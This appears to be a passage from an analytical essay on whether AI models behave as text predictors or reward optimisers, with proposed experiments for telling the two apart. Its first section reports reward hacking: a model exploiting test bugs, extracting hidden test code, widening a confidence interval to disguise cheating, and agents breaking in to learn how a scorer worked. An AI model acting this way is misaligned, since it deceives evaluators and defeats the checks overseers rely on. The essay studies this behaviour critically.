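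### Reward hacking

A model rewarded for code that passes a set of tests might alter the tests instead of fixing the code. We would expect this kind of reward hacking from an optimiser, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward, including a loophole that scores as well as a good solution.

METR (2026) detected so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not obtain a reliable time horizon. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR published no cheating rate but said that it was the highest it had detected in any public model tested in the same harness.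 The estimated horizon depends on what one does with the runs that involved cheating:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate is about level with that for Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

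Numerical rates of reward hacking are scarce. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. The share of all runs that succeeded by cheating could be much lower. If 100 runs produced 21 honest successes and four successful cheats, the cheats would make up 16 per cent of the successes but only 4 per cent of the runs. The summary also describes an agent that widened a confidence interval to make a cheated solution "look plausible".

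A predictor might also cheat, because people write about cheating, and on the persona account the model could be playing a character who cheats. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, which is compatible with either description. But a reward that failed to penalise cheating would explain why a model trained to be helpful cheats so often, and the frequency of cheating in human text does not. There is weaker evidence that the finished model pursues a high score. A model that often found hidden tests during training might keep looking for them out of habit, even where no reward is available.

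The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 raises the same question. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour, and reported the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents' apparent motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Nobody would have forecast this motive from the statistics of ordinary text, but it makes sense for systems trained on scores. However, the investigators reconstructed it from a single incident.

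### Systematic and inconsistent errors

If training for reward had made models into steady optimisers of slightly wrong goals, a model that failed the same task repeatedly should fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually gave models each task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 90 has a squared error of 100, all from bias. A second model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half also has an average squared error of 100, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first model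 and 1 for the second.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions need more reasoning, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had more error-incoherence, although their accuracy was similar. Model size had no uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were equally consistent or less so.

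In another experiment, they trained small transformers to predict each step of an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest point of a simple mathematical function. They then let the transformers continue from their own predicted steps. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned to aim for the right point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

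Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, leaves out how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent" while making hardly any errors. RobertM also argues that the paper's abstract emphasised the wrong results on model size, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most experiments. For the Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions.

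Other critics concentrate on the result about reasoning length. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long argument may make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one. If so, the comparison within each question would reveal only a property of the questions. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes.

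In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the Hot Mess researchers accepted that "coherence" was a confusing word and that their blog post had overstated the implications, and they revised the post. They still defended the result on task length as extremely robust. The correlation does hold across all their tasks, but its cause is unsettled and they tested models available in summer 2025, so it is a weak basis for forecasts about far more capable systems.

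Dividing errors into bias and variance is also a poor way to tell predictors from optimisers. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. But a model that always answers an altered riddle as if it were the original has high bias without pursuing any objective. A model that tries a different exploit on each run, and succeeds only sometimes, has high variance even if it is trying to raise its score every time. Their method also needs a known right answer, which limits its use for finding hidden goals.

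### Which description forecasts which error

If a model is best described as a predictor, its errors should change with how likely the answer is, even when the task stays the same. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count letters, it correctly answered 30 when there were 30 but also answered 30 when there were 29. The number 30 is much more common in text, and a reward for correct answers would not favour it over 29. If a model is best described as an optimiser, its errors should depend on how it is scored, as with GPT-5.6 Sol's search for hidden tests. Claude Haiku 4.5's contradictory answers about 3 + 5 fit neither pattern, and the persona account explains them only after the fact.

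An invented birthday fits both descriptions. Pretraining explains why the model produces a plausible date, and grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" explains why it states one at all. Cheating on a programming test can also fit both, if programmers often describe the trick online and training rewarded it. Inconsistency is even less informative, because any system that samples its tokens will vary from one run to the next, and so will an optimiser that is not yet good at reaching its goal.

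The same model can make both kinds of error. McCoy and colleagues expected o1 to do well on puzzles because OpenAI had optimised it for reasoning, but to remain somewhat sensitive to how likely a text is because it had probably also been trained heavily on prediction. Both expectations held, and they concluded that anyone forecasting a system's errors must consider every kind of optimisation that went into it.

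## What evidence would show that the prediction framing is outdated?

McCoy and colleagues could forecast GPT-4's errors because they specified that it was trained to predict internet text. Calling a system a predictor without saying what it predicts gives no basis for forecasting its behavior, so no evidence could count against the description.

Suppose a system draws its outputs from a distribution π. Its average loss as a predictor of some body of text *D* splits into two parts:

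E_{x∼D}[−ln π(x)] = H(D) + KL(D‖π)

H(D) is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor could not remove. The second term is the divergence between the text and the system. If *D* is the system's own output, the divergence is zero. Anything that produces random outputs, including a pair of dice, is therefore a perfect predictor of itself. In the earlier example of rain and snow, the overconfident model had a loss of 1.39 on human text, but its loss on its own output is 0.06. No other predictor could have a lower loss on that output.

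Knowing that developers used a prediction loss doesn't help much either. DeepMind trained AlphaZero's network partly with cross-entropy, to predict which moves its own search would favour, but AlphaZero doesn't blunder like a human player. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a similar case, in which a programming model's target is its own output when better informed. If the model tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint that lists the available tools, then trains the model to give the same probabilities without the hint as with it.

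The objective claim becomes testable when it specifies human text as the target of prediction. If an open model's developers release the versions from every stage of training, anyone can measure each version's loss on recent human writing. If the loss rises during reinforcement learning, the model is getting worse at what the claim says it is optimised for. OpenAI's finding that post-training damaged GPT-4's calibration is closely related evidence.

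A defender of the prediction framing could respond to evidence against it by saying that the finished model predicts something else, such as what an expert would write or what would earn a high reward. These claims are reasonable if made beforehand, because they imply different mistakes. People who call the system an optimiser should likewise say beforehand what reward it maximises, since any behaviour maximises some reward.

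Marks and colleagues discuss a testable version of the prediction framing, the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view. It holds that a fine-tuned model still predicts text, but with revised beliefs about the context the text comes from. Such a model should continue an ordinary document much as its author would. But when the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, outside any conversation, it always changed the subject at once. Because of this result and the biased coin tosses, they consider the view somewhat too strong.

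With human text as the target, each of the four claims has at least one test.

| Claim | Test | Would count against it | Would support it | Where the evidence stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Divide training compute according to the loss or reward it served | Most of it served rewards | Nearly all of it served the prediction of human text | Published for a few models, with very different results; otherwise only developers know |
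| Objective | Train a system with little or no human text | Ability as general as that of current models | Ability that stays narrow | Run in narrow fields; small general versions are feasible |
| Interface | Examine how the running model produces text | Tokens written in parallel, or reasoning that involves no tokens | One token drawn after another at every step | Run; working counterexamples exist |
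| Mechanism | Forecast behaviour from surface statistics and from a goal, where the two disagree | The goal forecasts better in new situations | Surface statistics forecast better | Parts of the test run; the full comparison is feasible |
| Economic | Record who settles the trade-offs in delegated work | Systems settle most of the important ones, with equally good results | People settle them, or results suffer when they don't | Isolated examples; companies hold the records |

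### How much of training is reinforcement learning?

The most detailed public accounts concern Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted how many hours graphics chips (GPUs) ran at each stage. The base of the larger model took 1,120,912 GPU-hours, including a round of supervised fine-tuning. The remaining post-training of its reasoning version took 96,561, or 8 per cent of the combined total. Across every model in the family, reinforcement learning accounted for 17 per cent of the total, which included all experiments and failed runs but not the generation of synthetic data.

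Cursor reports much higher shares. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says that Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining had. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85 per cent of the compute went into "additional training and RL". That figure includes further pretraining and the hint method, so the share driven by reward must be lower. Composer is a specialist programming model built on a general model from another company, Moonshot, so its training budget is a poor guide to how companies train general models.

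Statements about general models are vaguer. xAI trained Grok 4 by reinforcement learning on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, and Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* describes this as training "at pretraining scale". Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Without the Grok 3 figure, we can't work out how that compares with pretraining. If pretraining compute stayed the same, a tenfold increase could have taken reinforcement learning from 1 per cent of that amount to 10 per cent, or from 10 per cent to an equal amount. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million GPU-hours, but it had to assume how far xAI had scaled up from Grok 3.

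Reinforcement learning's share of compute also depends on whether the total is the final training run or all research and development. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small part of what OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax spent on compute for research and development. Morrison and colleagues give the range as 10 to 23 per cent. A company could therefore use most of the compute in its final run for reinforcement learning and still spend most of its total compute budget on something else.

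GPU-hours are an odd measure of how much a model learns, because reinforcement learning uses most of them to generate responses. For Olmo 3, generating a batch of responses took about eight times as long as training on it, and the GPUs that adjusted the weights were idle about three-quarters of the time. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) argues that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour from reinforcement learning than from pretraining.

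A reward that is either 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, however long the response. If the model succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the reward carries 0.47 bits on average. The Olmo 3 reasoning models wrote responses averaging over 10,000 tokens. If a pretraining text of that length supplied just one bit per token, it would, by this rough calculation, supply about 21,000 times as much information as the reward.

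By this measure, almost everything a model learns comes from prediction, even when reinforcement learning uses most of the compute. But the objective claim is about what the system is optimised for, which may take very little information to change. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, replacing about 4 per cent of a base model's tokens gave it nearly all the accuracy of the trained model. The compute share mainly helps to reject the strongest version of the claim, that developers optimise their models only for prediction.

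Giving reinforcement learning a large share of the training budget would not make pretraining unnecessary either. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looked for the best way to divide a fixed budget between the two. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. With a small budget, starting reinforcement learning earlier did not make up for starting it from a weaker model. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush also reports that a lower pretraining loss led to better performance after reinforcement learning.

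Researchers disagree about how much further the share can rise. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that using 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning improves performance as much as using 100 times as much when the model answers. He expects increases of that size to become impractical soon. Epoch AI agrees with much of his argument but considers the data on reinforcement learning limited.

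The boundary between the stages may also disappear. OpenAI already mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning in 2022. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares separate stages with a single run that adds ordinary training data to the reinforcement learning updates. On puzzles like those used in training, the single run was more accurate at small and large budgets, while separate stages were competitive in between. A single run has no stages to compare, so developers would have to report how much compute each part of the loss used.

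### Learning without human text

Training a system without human text would show whether it needs to start by learning to predict that text. Lin notes that AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human data. DeepMind extended the idea to mathematics with AlphaGeometry, whose language model was trained on about 100 million machine-generated examples. Combined with a symbolic deduction program, the model solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems. This shows that a predictor can work without human text, but the model still learned by predicting the next token of its examples, so it remains open whether a system can do without prediction. Lin adds that this kind of search works best when a program can score the results.

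DeepMind's AdA, an agent described in 2023, came closer to general ability. It learned by reinforcement learning on an enormous range of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, and it worked out how to do new tasks there about as quickly as people did. However, the new tasks all followed the rules of that same world.

Language models that learn "without data" usually start from a pretrained model. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 project by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, a model invented programming problems and learned from solving them. It needed no outside examples at this stage, but it began as Qwen2.5, which had been pretrained on human text. DeepSeek's R1-Zero also started from a pretrained model. Pretraining on synthetic text still depends indirectly on human data if the model that wrote the text learned from people.

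How much a model can learn after pretraining is also unsettled. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

A fair test would train a network from random weights on rewards in many different environments, then try it on unfamiliar tasks that need no language, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3. Questions about history or literature would be unfair, because the network would have had no chance to learn the answers. A cheaper version, which a university could afford, would train several small models on different amounts of human text, give them all the same reinforcement learning, and compare their scores on new games. If the models trained on less text scored almost as well, human text would look like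 a convenient starting point rather than a necessary one. A negative result, though, might only mean that the models were too small.

### Writing text out of order

The interface claim is the easiest to test, because engineers can build a model that works differently. Diffusion language models do not write from left to right. In 2025 Shen Nie and colleagues introduced LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. To train it, they chose a proportion *t* at random for each passage and replaced each token with a blank with that probability. The network saw the whole damaged passage, x_t, and gave probabilities for every missing token. Its loss was

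L = −E[ (1/t) Σ_{i blank} ln p(x_i | x_t) ]

The factor 1/*t* compensates for there being fewer blanks when *t* is small.

To answer a request, LLaDA starts with a response made entirely of blanks. It fills them all in, keeps the tokens with the highest probabilities and blanks out the others. It repeats this for several rounds until no blanks remain. Because the network uses the text on both sides of a blank, it can fill in the end of a sentence before the middle.

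A diffusion model that fills several blanks at once can choose words that don't fit together. Suppose a sentence needs the name of a city, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. If the model draws both words in the same round, it gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each for the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each for the second. Half the time it produces "New Angeles" or "Los York". Filling one blank per round avoids this but is slower. If the model also always filled the leftmost blank first, it would write one token after another, as an autoregressive model does.

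Diffusion models still learn to predict missing text because training compares the network's output with a right answer, which the hidden original provides. LLaDA's loss is also an upper bound on the negative log-probability the model assigns to the whole passage, so lowering it pushes the model towards giving human text a high probability, as ordinary pretraining does. A diffusion model is therefore evidence against the interface claim but is consistent with the objective claim.

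Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA on 2.3 trillion tokens and found it competitive with Llama 3 8B, a conventional model of the same size. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion, announced in May 2025, produced 1,479 tokens per second. It scored 30.9 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 28.5 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small conventional models. On difficult science questions, it scored 40.4 per cent, compared with 56.5 per cent for Flash-Lite. Later in 2025, LLaDA2.0 reached 100 billion parameters, but its developers made it by converting a model that had already learned to predict the next token.

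### Reasoning in hidden states

Other researchers have kept tokens for the final answer but removed them from the reasoning. A model that reasons in text has to reduce its activations to one token at each step and then read that token back in. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), by Shibo Hao and colleagues, presents a method called Coconut that skips this reduction and feeds the last layer's activations straight back in as the next input. Because the model doesn't pick a token at these intermediate steps, it can keep several possibilities open.

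Coconut's training began with examples that had written reasoning, then replaced the written steps with hidden ones, a few at a time. The training loss was still cross-entropy on the remaining text. Using GPT-2, Coconut solved 97.0 per cent of logic puzzles that require searching through a network of links, compared with 77.5 per cent for written reasoning. It did worse than written reasoning on school mathematics problems, solving 34.1 per cent compared with 42.9.

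Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens, using the usual next-token objective. The model passes its activations through the same block of layers repeatedly before it outputs each token, so it can use more computation on a hard problem without writing more. Its accuracy on reasoning problems improved with more repetitions.

Given these methods, the interface claim describes one design among several. Geiping's model fits the claim because it still draws one token after another, while Coconut fits it only when writing its answer. We can't infer from either result what leading commercial systems do, and the finished text alone isn't a reliable guide to how a company's model produced it.

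### Forecasting from text or from a goal

To test whether the prediction framing still describes how AI systems work, researchers need cases where surface statistics and a goal lead to different forecasts of what a system will do. They have found that one network plans rhymes ahead and that GPT-4 decodes a cipher less accurately when the answer is an unlikely sentence, but each result concerns a particular mechanism or error. Comparing the two forecasts with what the system does would show which description is more useful when nobody knows the mechanism in advance.

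Cursor's training of Composer 2.5 provides a suggestive example. In one exercise, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and rewarded the model for restoring it, as checked by tests. The model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the definition of a deleted function. A forecaster might have guessed that the model would look for such leftovers just from knowing that it was trying to pass the tests, but would have had little reason to expect this from how often the trick appears in programming text. However, Cursor chose the example afterwards and published no forecasts to compare it with.

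An experiment could use an invented set of commands. The model gets a manual in which "save" keeps a file and "torvin" erases it, or the other way round, and the user asks it to keep a file. A model that relies on surface statistics would favour "save" with either manual because of how people use the word, while a model that pursues the goal would favour whichever command keeps the file. Only the runs with the reversed manual can distinguish the two, because both models would favour "save" when the manual is not reversed.

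Researchers would fit both forecasters to the model's behaviour on other tasks, then fix their predictions before the new runs began. Suppose the model uses the working command in 80 of 100 reversed runs. If the goal forecaster gave that command a probability of 0.9, its average log-probability would be −0.54. If the surface forecaster gave it 0.2, its average would be −1.33, which is worse than the −0.69 from assigning a probability of 0.5 every time.

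As controls, the researchers should use many pairs of words and ask the model to erase files as often as to keep them. They should also ask it separately what each command does, since a model that misread the manual would look as if it were following word frequencies. Finally, they should run the base model and each later version on the same tasks.

The researchers would also need a base model as a third forecaster, because it can infer a goal from text and predict what a person with that goal would do. If its predictions were as good as the goal forecaster's, the result would still count against surface matching, but it would not show whether the finished model pursues the goal or imitates someone who does. To find out, the researchers could train two copies of the model with different rewards, one of which deducts points for every command, and see whether the difference in their behavior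 carries over to a new environment. These experiments are feasible with open models, but no published study seems to have combined them.

### Who sets the trade-offs?

To test the economic claim, researchers would need records of delegated work. For each tradeoff between cost, speed, risk and quality, they would note whether the user had specified the balance, seen and approved it, or never known about it. They could then show users the tradeoffs they hadn't known about and ask what they would have chosen. If users would usually have made the same choices as the system, it estimated their preferences well. If their choices would have differed, people were no longer supplying the judgment for that part of the work.

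Cursor's models already decide how much effort to put into each task. Cursor trained Composer 1.5 to answer easy problems quickly and to keep thinking about hard ones until it finds a satisfying answer. The later Composer 2.5 also adjusts its effort to the task, and because Cursor charges for it by the token, that choice affects both the quality of the work and the bill. Cursor sets the general balance between speed and thoroughness during training, and the model applies it to each request.

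Cursor also uses people's interactions with Composer as a source of reward, and releases improved versions several times a day. Users therefore influence the balance through their reactions, which training turns into a policy, although most of them have probably never thought about what the balance should be.

The companies that run these systems could use their logs to measure how often this happens and how much is at stake. Outside researchers could run a smaller study in which volunteers delegate the same purchase to an agent. The purchase would involve a hidden conflict, such as a cheaper supplier that often delivers late. Half the volunteers would learn of the conflict before the agent chose and tell it what to prioritize. Comparing their instructions with the agent's choices for the other half would show whether the agent tends to make the trade-off that users would have made.
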